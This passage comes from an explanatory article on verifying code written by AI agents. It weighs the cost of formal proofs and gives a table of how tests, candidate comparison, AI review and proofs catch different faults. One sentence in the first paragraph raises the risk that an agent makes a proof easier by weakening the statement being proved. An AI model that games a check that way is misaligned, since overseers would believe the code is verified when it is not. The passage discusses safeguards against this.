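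Proofs also add to the cost of later changes. In the most expensive repair, the agent added 31 lines of ordinary code and 196 lines of proof, for about $44. That is cheap compared with human labour, but every change to verified code may require similar work. Somebody also has to check that the agent doesn't make the proof easier by weakening the statement being proved. And Axon's specification is the definition of what the source language means, so if that definition is wrong, the compiler will reproduce the error.

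### Matching checks to hidden properties

These checks are worth combining because they miss different problems. Tests can cover a compiler's unverified parser, random inputs can expose a difference that no test author considered, and a reviewer can object to code whose output is correct. But two checks that miss the same problems add little to each other, as when the same model writes the program, the tests and the review.

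Osmani notes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to gain understanding from reading one another's changes. Even a good combination of checks does little to replace that understanding. An automatic check helps people understand the code only if it gives somebody a reason to look, such as a disagreement between candidates or a contradiction in the specification.

| Check | Wrong behaviour | Vulnerabilities | Poor maintainability | Lost understanding |
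|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Expose overfitting until reuse wears them out | Only with security tests | Only by trying later changes on the code | No help |
| Agent-written tests | Catch later breakage, but may repeat the agent's misreadings | Only the attacks they include | Make changes safer without improving the structure | Record what the code should do, but rarely why |
| Comparing candidates | Exposes faults that the candidates don't share | Misses flaws that leave the output unchanged | No help | Shows choices that the specification left open |
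| AI review | Caught about half of the wrong patches that had passed tests | Found 33–78% in one benchmark | Finds some problems, but people find more | Helps only if people study the comments |
| Formal proof | Rules out every violation of the stated property | Rules out only those the statement covers | No help, and changes may need new proofs | Gives people an exact statement, but not the reasons for the design |
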